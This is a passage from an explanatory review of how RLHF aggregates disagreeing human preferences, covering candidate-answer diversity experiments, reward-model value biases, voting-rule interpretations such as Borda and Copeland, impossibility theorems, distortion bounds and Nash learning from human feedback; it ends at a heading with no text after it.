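To test whether this matters for training, the team paired prompts from the PRISM dataset with three kinds of candidate answers: independent samples from Llama 3.3 70B, the original PRISM answers from 21 models, and diverse answers from Llama 3.3 70B alone. A GPT-4o judge, rather than people, always picked the answer closest to one target value, such as traditional values. The team then tried to teach that preference to two Llama models in four ways: putting ten examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on the chosen answers, fine-tuning followed by DPO, and fine-tuning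 followed by GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that here used the judge's verdicts as its reward.

The table gives results for the smaller model, which has 8 billion parameters. Each figure is the tuned model's win rate against the original, with the same judge deciding which answer better fits the target value, so 50% means no change.

| Method | Traditional: one model | Traditional: 21 models | Traditional: diverse answers | Survival: one model | Survival: 21 models | Survival: diverse answers |
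|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples in the prompt | 49% | 51% | 53% | 40% | 49% | 43% |
| Fine-tuning on chosen answers | 50% | 56% | 70% | 47% | 61% | 74% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 49% | 56% | 81% | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 51% | 58% | 83% | 49% | 65% | 80% |

The methods learned almost nothing from one model's ordinary samples. Answers from 21 models helped a little, and diverse answers from one model helped much more, except when the examples were only in the prompt. The pattern was similar for the larger model. Diverse answers also made it easier to teach the values that models already tend to express. With DPO, the smaller model's win rate for self-expression rose from 68% with one model's ordinary samples to 96% with diverse answers.

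The same judge chose every winner, so the experiment separates the effect of the candidate set from the problem of careless raters. When the answers didn't differ on the target value, the judge often had no basis for choosing, and the team broke ties arbitrarily. The judge's mistakes also matter less here because the same judge did the labeling and the evaluation, and the question is whether a model can learn that judge's preference at all.

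The case for negatively correlated sampling is weaker than the case against ordinary sampling. If models cannot learn two of the broadest known differences in values from ordinary data, they are unlikely to learn subtler ones from it. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that success on these two dimensions doesn't show that the method would bring out other values. The survey was similarly limited because people chose among answers the researchers had curated to differ in ways they already expected to matter.

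### Do standard datasets contain value differences?

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion using a different method in *Value Drifts*. They tracked the stances that small Llama and Qwen models took on topics such as immigration and abortion during post-training. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers changed the stances quickly. Preference tuning on two popular public datasets then changed them very little. The researchers found that the chosen and rejected answers in those datasets differed mostly in style and hardly at all in stance.

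They then built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. With these pairs, DPO strongly amplified a stance that the model already favoured, but moved the model only partway towards the opposite one. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm often used in RLHF, barely changed the model's stance on immigration, probably because of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. A smaller penalty allowed larger changes. So the candidate answers must contain the relevant disagreement for a model to learn it from comparisons, but that may not be enough.

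### The Community Alignment dataset

Meta used negatively correlated sampling to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Raters chose among four answers in conversations of two to four turns, and Meta told them to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company might value. In the first turn, three answers came from the request for diverse values and the fourth was an ordinary one. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study disagreement about the same answers. For 44% of the comparisons, raters explained their choice in their own words. They could mention a value that no answer contained, but the standard loss does not use these comments.

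Llama 3.3 70B wrote all the answers, so the dataset covers the range of values that this model produces when asked for diversity. Meta also excluded some subjects, including politics and human rights, when it generated the set prompts, though raters could raise them in their own prompts.

In an outside test, *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) used DPO on Community Alignment data to try to bring a Llama model closer to a country's average values, as measured by a separate survey of managers. It found moderate gains for India and none for Brazil. This is a demanding test for Community Alignment because Zhang and colleagues had found that preferences varied mostly within countries.

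In Agarwal and colleagues' dataset, PLURAL, the answers in every pair contrast in values, because language models wrote them to fit or oppose real people's survey responses. DPO on PLURAL brought models closer to all five countries tested. But after DPO, the models kept only about 18% of the variation between the countries' profiles, compared with 30% after supervised fine-tuning alone. Training can therefore lose differences in values even when the offered answers contain them.

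### Values that the reward model starts with

If comparisons leave a question open, the reward model's answer has to come from elsewhere, and one source is the existing language model that developers usually build it from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that reward models keep some of that language model's leanings. They had ten leading public reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as a reply to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about agency, or individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about communion, or relationships, such as "love" and "family".

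The researchers found the same difference in the word probabilities of the original pretrained models. They also trained new reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same comparisons with the same settings. The gap narrowed during training, but mostly closing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models built on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, still differed from both at that point.

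One-word answers are very different from ordinary conversation, and the new reward models were small, at 2 to 3 billion parameters. Christian and colleagues also didn't vary the candidate sets, so their results don't show whether more varied answers would remove the bias faster. But their controlled experiment shows that the same choices by the same raters can produce reward models with different values. A developer who uses one family of models throughout gives that family influence at several points, because it generates the candidate answers and serves as both the reward model's starting point and the reference model.

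### How alike are different models' answers?

Sampling from several companies' models may add little variety to a candidate set, because different models often give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

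These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two good answers to the same request would normally be. For scale, Jiang and colleagues gave only the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, 0.1 to 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that answers to the same request have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas. Some sameness remained after this correction, as pairs of answers in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. People have used that metaphor since antiquity, so a comparison with human answers is needed to tell whether the models are more uniform than people.

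*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 open models with volunteers who had answered the same prompts in 13 languages. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.750, compared with 0.657 for answers from different people, and the models were more alike in every language except Basque. Repeated answers from one model were even more alike, at 0.857. There were only about three human answers per prompt, and the models' answers were about four times as long. The team ruled out length as the explanation for one model repeating itself, but didn't check whether it explained the similarity between different models.

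The evidence therefore supports Zhang and colleagues' claim that adding models is a weak way to add variety, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The evidence is also only indirect about values, because two answers can use the same metaphor to express different values, or different metaphors to express the same values. Like Zhang and colleagues, Schaeffer and colleagues found that instructions can help. Among the answers they could classify, asking for a less predictable metaphor reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35%, but it didn't significantly increase the number of distinct ideas.

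## What rule does one reward model apply when raters disagree?

Raters can disagree even when each one is careful and consistent and the candidate set contains every answer people want. Suppose somebody asks a chatbot what to do about a brother who hasn't repaid a loan. Answer A advises demanding the money, B advises raising the subject gently, and C advises letting it go. Sixty percent of the raters rank the answers A, B, C. The other 40% rank them B, C, A because they would rather lose the money than start a fight.

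A beats B by 60 to 40 and beats C by the same margin, so we might expect it to get the top score. But fitting the Bradley-Terry model gives the top score to B, because the fitted scores rank answers by their average win rate against the others:

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 |

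This is a voting rule called the Borda count. In an election with three candidates, each voter gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and none to their last. Here B averages 1.4 points per rater, A averages 1.2 and C averages 0.4, which is twice their win rates in the table. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same pattern of votes for five people choosing a colour. Three of them rank blue first, but red wins by 7 points to 6.

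### Why the scores follow the Borda count

The proof takes one prompt with a fixed set of answers. It assumes that raters compare every pair equally often, and that we have enough comparisons to know the exact share $p(a,b)$ of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$. It also assumes that the reward model can give each answer any score. The loss is then

$$L(r)=-\sum_{a\neq b}p(a,b)\,\log\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)$$

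where each pair appears twice, once for each possible winner. At the best-fitting scores, the derivative of the loss with respect to every score is zero. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ is $\sigma(z)-1$, so the two terms for $a$ and $b$ contribute the following to the derivative for $r(a)$:

$$p(a,b)\big[\sigma(r(a)-r(b))-1\big]+p(b,a)\,\sigma(r(a)-r(b))=\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)-p(a,b)$$

The simplification works because $p(a,b)+p(b,a)=1$. Adding up these contributions over every other answer $b$, and setting the total to zero, gives

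$$\sum_{b\neq a}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)=\sum_{b\neq a}p(a,b)$$

The left side is the number of wins the fitted model predicts for $a$ in one comparison with each other answer, and the right side is the average number it actually gets. So the fit reproduces each answer's overall win rate, even if it gets individual pairs wrong.

The last step is to show that a higher average win rate means a higher score. Let $f(t)=\sum_c\sigma(t-r(c))$, where the sum runs over all the answers. For an answer $a$, $f(r(a))$ equals the right side of the equation above plus $\tfrac12$, because comparing $a$ with itself adds $\sigma(0)=\tfrac12$. If $a$ has a higher average win rate than $b$, then $f(r(a))>f(r(b))$, and since $f$ is increasing, $r(a)>r(b)$. Conversely, if $r(a)>r(b)$, then $f(r(a))>f(r(b))$, so $a$ has the higher average win rate.

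In the loan example, the best-fitting scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. These scores imply that A beats B 42% of the time, but the true figure is 60%. Xing's example of limited attention produced a similar reversal, but here no rater has overlooked anything. With $\lambda=0.1$ and a reference model that favours neither answer, training turns the small gap between the scores for A and B into odds of about 21 to 1 for B over A.

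The equation that matches predicted wins to actual wins is much older than RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace it to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957, in each case assuming that the Bradley-Terry model had generated the data. In 2009, Anderson and colleagues published the result about Borda rankings in nearly its present form. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied it to RLHF and proved that it still holds when training includes a small penalty on large scores. Such a penalty is necessary when, for example, one answer beats all the others unanimously, because the loss then keeps falling as that answer's score rises. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, conclude more generally that a loss function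 can act as a voting rule even when its designers intend to stay neutral.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues studied what happens when raters' choices depend on something the reward model has no information about, which they call hidden context. It can be the rater's identity, the time of year, a passing mistake or the criterion the rater was applying. If $u(a,z)$ is the utility of answer $a$ in context $z$, then $p(a,b)$ is the share of contexts in which $a$ has higher utility than $b$, counting ties as half. The proof above uses only these shares, so the Borda result holds whatever produced them.

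Their main example is a company whose chatbot helps American students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, aid for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and would rather read about something else, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but some low-income students may never learn how they could afford college.

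If 80% of customers prefer an answer that doesn't mention the grant and there are only two answers, almost any voting rule will choose that answer, not just the Borda count. The comparisons don't record how much more the other 20% have at stake, and the reward model has no data on which users need the information.

Hidden context can also come from the developer's instructions. In Anthropic's public dataset, raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, but a reward model trained on all of them gets no information about which criterion applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. A model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons scored the harmful reply above a safe one for 52.4% of the prompts, and one trained only on harmlessness did so for 3.7%. The model trained on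 both did so for 25.1%, which reflects a compromise between the two criteria that nobody had explicitly chosen.

### Broad acceptability and its price

There is a good case for choosing B in the loan example. Every rater puts B first or second, whereas 40% put A last. If a chatbot has to give everyone the same advice, it seems reasonable to prefer advice that almost nobody minds. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring this kind of broad acceptance over a narrow majority's support.

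The same tendency can make answers bland. If half of the raters rank a funny eulogy first and half rank it last, its average win rate is 50%, so it scores below a conventional eulogy that everybody ranks slightly above the middle.

A more serious objection is that the result depends on which other answers are in the candidate set. If we remove C from the loan example, A beats B by 60 to 40 and gets the top score. C is nobody's first choice, and the tuned model would almost never write it, yet its presence during training determines whether the model recommends A or B.

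The result also depends on how often each answer appears. Suppose a developer samples candidate answers from a model and compares random pairs, counting two copies of the same answer as a tie. Even if the raters' opinions stay the same, B gets the top score when C makes up more than 20% of the samples, and A gets it when C makes up less. So the model that writes the candidates affects the result even when they include every answer that people want.

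### Near-duplicate answers

Suppose the candidate set for the loan question contains A, C and four wordings of B, and raters are evenly split between the wordings. A still wins 60% of its comparisons. Each wording of B now wins only 58%, because most of its comparisons are against the other wordings, so B loses the top score to A.

Voting theorists call such duplicates clones. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that standard reward learning is sensitive even to approximate clones, and proposed reweighting the loss to fix this. They represent each answer as a point in a space where similar answers are close together, and weight it by the share of the space closer to it than to any other answer. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights.

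For example, three answers at corners of a square might have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If we add a near-copy of the last one, the two versions together have a weight of 0.42, and the others fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. In the loan example, four wordings of B would share roughly the weight a single wording had before.

Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris", with GPT-4o mini simulating raters who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-duplicate answers changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art under the standard loss, but barely changed the scores under the weighted loss. The team built this case to demonstrate the problem, and they warn that it doesn't show how often near-duplicates cause trouble in practice.

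Someone also has to choose how the method measures similarity. Two answers that differ only by a "not" may be very close in one representation but far apart in another. The reweighting also doesn't solve the problem of C, which differs from A and B and so keeps a substantial weight.

### Majority labels and Copeland's rule

Some developers apply a different voting rule without changing the loss. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems first reduce the raters' choices on each pair to a single label by majority vote. Every $p(a,b)$ is then 1 or 0, and the fitted scores rank answers by how many of these majority votes they win, which is Copeland's rule. In the loan example, A wins two, B wins one and C wins none, so A gets the top score.

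Removing C no longer changes the result, since A beats B either way. Copeland's rule always puts an answer first if it beats every other answer by majority. However, a 51% majority counts as much as a 99% majority, and the 40% of raters who put A last have no effect on the result. Majority voting therefore determines how much weight a minority gets, even if a developer thinks of it as a way to clean noisy data.

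*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects majority preferences when one person labels each comparison, as was mostly the case for InstructGPT. But the "majority" for each pair is then only that person's preference. If the dataset contains many wordings of A, B and C, and each pair is labelled once by a random rater, the average win rates will again approximate the Borda count for the whole population.

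### Overruling a unanimous preference

When each answer's score can be set independently, Bradley-Terry fitting never reverses a unanimous preference. If everybody prefers $a$ to $b$, then $a$ does at least as well as $b$ against every other answer and also beats $b$, so $a$ has a higher average win rate. Real reward models instead calculate scores from a limited number of parameters. This allows them to score answers that weren't in the training data, but it also means that changing one answer's score can change the scores of others.

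Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that this can lead a reward model to contradict every rater. They studied linear reward models, which describe each answer by a fixed list of features and learn one weight per feature. Their counterexample is easier to follow with some numbers filled in. Suppose the features are detail and warmth, and there are three answers:

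| Answer | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | 1 |
| R | 0 | 0 |

Two thirds of the raters like detail but care four times as much about warmth, so they rank the answers P, Q, R. The other third dislike detail and don't care about warmth, so they rank them R, Q, P. The raters split two to one on every pair, and the best-fitting scores are evenly spaced. Detail alone produces that spacing, so the reward model gives detail a weight of about 0.47 and warmth a weight of zero.

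If we add a variant of R with slightly less detail (−0.02) and slightly more warmth (0.01), both groups prefer it to R, the majority because it is warmer and the minority because it is less detailed. The reward model still scores it below R, because it has less detail and the model gives warmth no weight. The unanimous comparison hardly affects the weights, since the two answers have nearly identical features. (Ge and colleagues also add near-copies of P and Q, so that the additions barely change the fit.) Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, point out an incorrect parameter value in the published proof, but correcting it leaves the theorem intact.

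Ge and colleagues proved that any linear method that uses only the majority winner of each pair can also reverse a unanimous preference. They propose a method that ranks answers from the top down. For each position, it considers the answers that a linear model can place there without contradicting the raters' unanimous choices, and picks the one that beats the most other answers by majority vote. The resulting ranking respects unanimous preferences, and it follows majority preferences when they are consistent and a linear model can represent them. But the method requires knowing the majority's choice on every pair, which a developer could only estimate.

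A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily help either. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) extended the result to polynomials of any fixed degree and to small neural networks with one hidden layer. They argue that raters' disagreements effectively limit how large the parameters can grow, and that within this limit, common comparisons and comparisons between very different answers influence the parameters most. For linear models, they could guarantee that the model respects unanimous preferences by choosing the data so that comparisons point evenly in all directions and the answers in each pair are equally far apart. Even then, the model could contradict a consistent majority.

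It isn't clear how much this matters in practice. In the counterexample, the two answers in the reversed pair are almost the same, so choosing the wrong one does little harm. Large groups of raters are also rarely unanimous, and developers often train the features along with the weights instead of fixing them. But on a real dataset, Nasipuri and colleagues found that their linear method violated unanimous or majority preferences 16% less often than a linear Bradley-Terry model, so such violations also occur outside invented examples. Hollender and Kraiczy think unanimity is more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model could then prefer an answer that is both less helpful and more harmful.

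### Can raters gain by misreporting?

Raters who understand the Borda count can sometimes get a result they prefer by lying. In the loan example, A's supporters lose because they truthfully say they prefer B to C. If slightly more than a third of them instead claim to prefer C to B, while still answering truthfully about A, B's average win rate falls below 0.6 and A gets the top score.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, proved in the 1970s, shows that if a voting rule always picks a single winner and any of three or more options can win, then either one voter decides everything or someone can sometimes gain by lying about their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of result to RLHF. It shows that with one existing method for combining raters' rewards, a single dishonest rater can make the outcome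 almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case, by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody, including the rater, cares about.

They also proved that with $k$ raters, any method under which nobody can ever gain by lying achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average welfare in the worst case, or 1% with 100 raters.

Their alternative reduces what raters can gain by lying, but doesn't rule lying out. It estimates separate reward parameters for each rater, then takes the median of each parameter across raters. If three raters' values for a parameter are 1, 2 and 9, the third can report 900 without changing the median. The method also evaluates possible models pessimistically, to allow for errors in these estimates. Under some restrictive assumptions, it approaches the best result as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. It needs a record of who made each choice, and enough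 data from each rater to estimate that person's preferences. In *Principled RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024), raters report probabilities instead of choosing a winner, and a mechanism based on auction theory makes honest reporting their best strategy.

These results describe what raters could gain by lying, but they aren't evidence that raters do lie. A contractor judging thousands of unrelated prompts has little reason to. The risk is probably greater when a company learns from public feedback, because a group can coordinate its votes on a subject it cares about.

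### Do impossibility theorems rule out fair pooling?

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) makes the much more general argument that RLHF cannot align one AI system with everybody by democratic means. The argument relies on two theorems from economics. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a collective ranking can meet all the conditions in this table. The right-hand column shows how Bradley-Terry fitting does on each condition when every answer's score can be set independently.

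| Arrow's condition | Does reward learning meet it? |
|---|---|
| The method works for any combination of individual rankings | Yes |
| If everybody prefers $a$ to $b$, $a$ ranks above $b$ | Yes, but models with limited parameters can fail |
| The order of $a$ and $b$ depends only on how people rank those two | No: removing C reverses A and B |
| The collective ranking is transitive: if $a$ is above $b$ and $b$ above $c$, then $a$ is above $c$ | Yes, because each answer has one score |
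| No single person always gets their way | Yes |

So Arrow's theorem applies, and it explains why the rule had to have some defect. Here, the defect is that the ranking of two answers depends on which other answers are included, and a developer may find that tolerable. Mishra concludes from the theorem that there is "no unique voting rule" for training AI democratically, but Arrow's claim is different, namely that no rule meets every condition.

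Mishra gives an example in which reasonable rules disagree. In it, 30% of raters rank three answers 1, 2, 3, another 45% rank them 2, 3, 1, and the other 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. If we count first choices, answer 2 wins. If we eliminate answer 3 and transfer its votes, answer 1 wins by 55 to 45. (Mishra attributes these results to the wrong rules, but the rules do disagree.) The majority preferences also form a cycle: answer 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1. No set of scores can agree with all three majorities. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that such a cycle exists whenever no answer beats all the others.

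The majorities in the loan example give the consistent ranking A, B, C, with no cycle, so Arrow's theorem does not force a developer to put B first. This is typical of disagreements along a single line, such as from confrontation to letting the matter go. If each rater likes answers less the further they are from a favourite point on that line, majority preferences never form a cycle. Arrow's theorem requires a method to work for any combination of rankings, but on some questions people's actual rankings may be much less likely to produce cycles.

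Arrow also assumed that the method uses only people's rankings of the options. Park and colleagues note that asking for numerical ratings or probabilities is a way around the theorem. A reward model's scores don't provide this information by themselves, because a large gap between two scores can come from many raters agreeing, even if none of them cares very much. A chatbot can also give different answers to different people, an option that Arrow's framework leaves out.

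Mishra's second argument uses a theorem by Amartya Sen about individual rights. Sen proved that if at least two people each have the final say over some private matter, no method of combining preferences can always respect both those rights and unanimous preferences. Mishra illustrates this with three statements about a political party: (1) it is fascist, (2) it isn't fascist, and (3) its agenda is complicated. One rater ranks them 3, 1, 2 and the other ranks them 2, 3, 1.

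These rankings don't produce a conflict. If the first rater has the final say between 1 and 3, and the second has it between 2 and 3, the result is 2, 3, 1, which contradicts no unanimous preference. There would be a conflict if the second rater's ranking were 1, 2, 3. Both raters would then prefer 1 to 2, but the second would decide that 2 ranks above 3, and the first would decide that 3 ranks above 1.

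The theorem is correct despite the faulty example, but it applies less to chatbots than Mishra suggests. Sen's conflict arises when people have preferences about each other's private affairs and society has to settle everything at once. A chatbot could follow each user's wishes in that user's own conversations, although a single reward for everybody doesn't do this. Sen also proved only that no method works for every possible combination of preferences, so it doesn't follow that any AI trained with RLHF "will be misaligned with every user in some dimension", as Mishra claims.

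Mishra's practical recommendations are more persuasive than the impossibility argument. One is to build systems for particular groups of users instead of for everybody. Another is for developers to publish the voting rule they use, for instance in the model's documentation. To be useful, the disclosure would also have to explain how the developer sampled the candidate answers, since in the loan example the sampling alone can decide between A and B.

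## How much do users lose when one reward stands for all of them?

In the loan example, standard reward learning gives the top score to B (raise the subject gently), although 60% of the raters rank A (demand the money) first. Whether this leaves users worse off depends on how strongly they feel, which rankings don't record. Suppose we could measure each answer's utility for each person on a scale from 0 to 1. Both populations in this table rank the answers exactly as before, but in one the majority is flexible and in the other it is insistent:

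| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flexible majority:** utility for the 60% | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Utility for the other 40% | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Average welfare | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| **Insistent majority:** utility for the 60% | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Utility for the other 40% | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Average welfare | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.36 |

If raters always choose the answer they prefer, the two populations produce identical comparisons, so RLHF favours B in both. B is the best choice when the majority is flexible, but when the majority is insistent, average welfare is only half what it could have been. Copeland's rule picks A in both, which is best when the majority is insistent but gives an average welfare of 0.60 instead of 0.94 when it is flexible.

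No method can do well in both cases, because they produce identical data and the method must treat them the same way. The safest compromise is to write A 58% of the time and B 42%. Even then, the best answer for either population would give its users about 1.27 times the average welfare they get from the compromise.

Average welfare suits comparison data better than most other goals. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues point out that adding a constant to one person's utilities doesn't change that person's choices, but can change who is worst off. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of people's utilities ranks the answers the same way regardless of those constants, and they consider equal weights the natural choice. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) adopts the same goal. But Shirali and colleagues show that nobody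 can learn average welfare from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data.

### What raters' mistakes reveal

Real raters sometimes pick the answer they like less, and they do so more often when the two answers are close. These mistakes are useful because they contain information about how strongly people feel. Suppose a rater picks $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma\big(\beta(u(x)-u(y))\big)$, where $u$ is that rater's utility and $\beta$ is the inverse temperature. With $\beta=5$, a rater picks an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 about 99.3% of the time, but over one worth 0.9 only 62% of the time.

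The two populations now produce different data. With a flexible majority, A beats B in only 38% of comparisons, because the majority often picks B by mistake and the minority almost never picks A. With an insistent majority, A beats B in 70% of comparisons. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the data scores B highest in the first case and A highest in the second, and both results are correct.

However, Halpern and colleagues explain that populations with different average welfare can produce the same win rates, even when there are only two answers. This happens because the logistic curve flattens as the utility gap grows, so very strong preferences affect the win rates less than they should.

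*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) gives an example of how much users can lose. With $\beta=5$, suppose 10% of people have a utility of 1 for one special answer and 0 for all the others. The remaining 90% have a utility of 0 for the special answer and 0.044 for each of the others. The minority picks the special answer over any other 99.3% of the time and the majority does so 44.5% of the time, which averages to 50%. Every other pair also splits evenly, so no method can find the special answer except by guessing. Yet its average utility is 0.10, compared with 0.04 for each of the others. The minority's utility gap is 23 times the majority's, but it moves the choice probability only 9 times as far from 50%.

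### The loss that no method can rule out

Gölz and colleagues measure such losses by an alignment method's distortion:

$$\text{distortion}=\sup_{\text{populations}}\;\frac{\text{best achievable average welfare}}{\text{average welfare the trained model delivers}}$$

A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that in the worst case users get half of what they could have had. The team proved that if each rater makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

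$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

The bound is about 1.08 at $\beta=1$ and 2.53 at $\beta=5$. Gölz and colleagues suggest $\beta\approx4.6$ as a plausible value, at which people pick their least favourite answer over their favourite 1% of the time. The bound is then 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case.

The bound rises with $\beta$, so the worst case is worse with more reliable raters. This is because they make fewer of the mistakes that reveal how strongly they feel. The idea of distortion comes from older research on voting, in which voters never make mistakes. In that setting, the unavoidable loss grows with the number of options, and the Borda count has no finite bound.

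With noisy raters and no KL penalty, the Borda count and RLHF both have finite distortion bounds. RLHF's distortion is at most the square of the expression above, which is 6.4 at $\beta=5$. For large $\beta$, it is at least about $\beta$, twice the unavoidable minimum.

### How a limit on training can make the loss much larger

RLHF's worst case is far worse when training must keep the model close to the reference model. Gölz and colleagues study a fixed limit on the KL divergence, which they prove is equivalent to the usual penalty with a suitable weight $\lambda$. For a fair comparison, they measure the trained model against the best model within the same limit.

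Their counterexample has three answers, D, E and F. Suppose $\beta=5$ and 97% of people have utilities of 0.2 for D, 0 for E and 1 for F. The other 3% have a utility of 1 for E and 0 for D and F. Average welfare is 0.19 for D, 0.03 for E and 0.97 for F.

Now suppose that F makes up 99% of the candidate answers, so that D and E face F in nearly all their comparisons. Both usually lose, but E wins slightly more often (3.6% of the time, against 3.2% for D), because the 3% of people who want E almost always choose it. The reward model therefore scores E above D, although raters choose D 71% of the time when they compare the two directly.

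This does harm only if training can't make the model write F, which has the highest score. Suppose the reference model writes D and E equally often and almost never writes F. The KL limit then prevents training from making F common but still lets it shift probability between D and E. RLHF shifts nearly all the probability to E, and users get 0.03 instead of 0.19, a ratio of about 6.5.

The ratio can grow exponentially with $\beta$, because at a larger $\beta$ a much smaller group that wants E can still change which answer scores higher. At $\beta=10$, with a utility of 0.1 for D, 0.02% of users is enough, and the ratio is about 500. Gölz and colleagues also show that if developers don't choose the two answers in a pair independently, no bound that depends only on $\beta$ holds for RLHF.

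### Maximal lotteries and NLHF

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), proposed by Munos and colleagues, avoids these problems because it doesn't score each answer. It trains the model towards a distribution of answers that no other distribution beats in pairwise comparison. For a single prompt and without a KL limit, such a distribution is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery.

A lottery is useful when majority preferences form a cycle, as in Mishra's example. There, answer 1 beats answer 2 by 55 to 45, answer 2 beats answer 3 by 75 to 25, and answer 3 beats answer 1 by 70 to 30. Whichever answer a model always gives, most people prefer some other answer. The maximal lottery writes answer 1 half of the time, answer 2 40% of the time and answer 3 10% of the time. Against answer 1, it wins

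$$0.5\times0.5+0.4\times0.45+0.1\times0.7=0.5$$

of comparisons, counting a tie as half a win, and it also wins exactly half against answers 2 and 3. So no rival can beat it, including any other mixture of the three.

If one answer beats every other by majority, the maximal lottery always picks it. In the loan example with raters who make no mistakes, that answer is A, and removing C doesn't change that. Halpern and colleagues note that adding exact copies of an answer doesn't affect the lottery either, though adding near-copies can.

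A language model has too many possible answers to list, so the lottery can't be calculated directly. NLHF instead approximates it through self-play, in which the model is trained against versions of itself and a preference model predicts which of two answers people would prefer.

Gölz and colleagues proved that NLHF achieves the best possible guarantee. The proof is short. Write $k=\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12$. For utility gaps $d$ between 0 and 1, the logistic curve lies between two straight lines:

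$$k\,d\;\le\;\sigma(\beta d)-\tfrac12\;\le\;\tfrac{\beta}{4}\,d$$

The upper line is the curve's tangent at zero, and the lower one joins its two endpoints. Because utilities lie between 0 and 1, it follows that for every person

$$\sigma\big(\beta(u(x)-u(y))\big)-\tfrac12\;\le\;\tfrac{\beta}{4}\,u(x)-k\,u(y)$$

Let $W$ be average welfare, $\pi$ the distribution that NLHF finds, and $\pi^*$ the distribution with the highest average welfare within the KL limit. If we average the inequality over people and over the answers that $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ write, the left side becomes the win rate of $\pi$ against $\pi^*$, minus one half. This can't be negative, because no permitted rival beats $\pi$. So

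$$0\le\tfrac{\beta}{4}\,W(\pi)-k\,W(\pi^*),\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad\frac{W(\pi^*)}{W(\pi)}\le\frac{\beta}{4k}=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

The last expression equals the unavoidable minimum. The argument uses only the win rate for each pair, so it doesn't matter how often raters saw that pair. In the example with D, E and F, NLHF favours D over E because D wins their direct comparison.

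### A defence of RLHF

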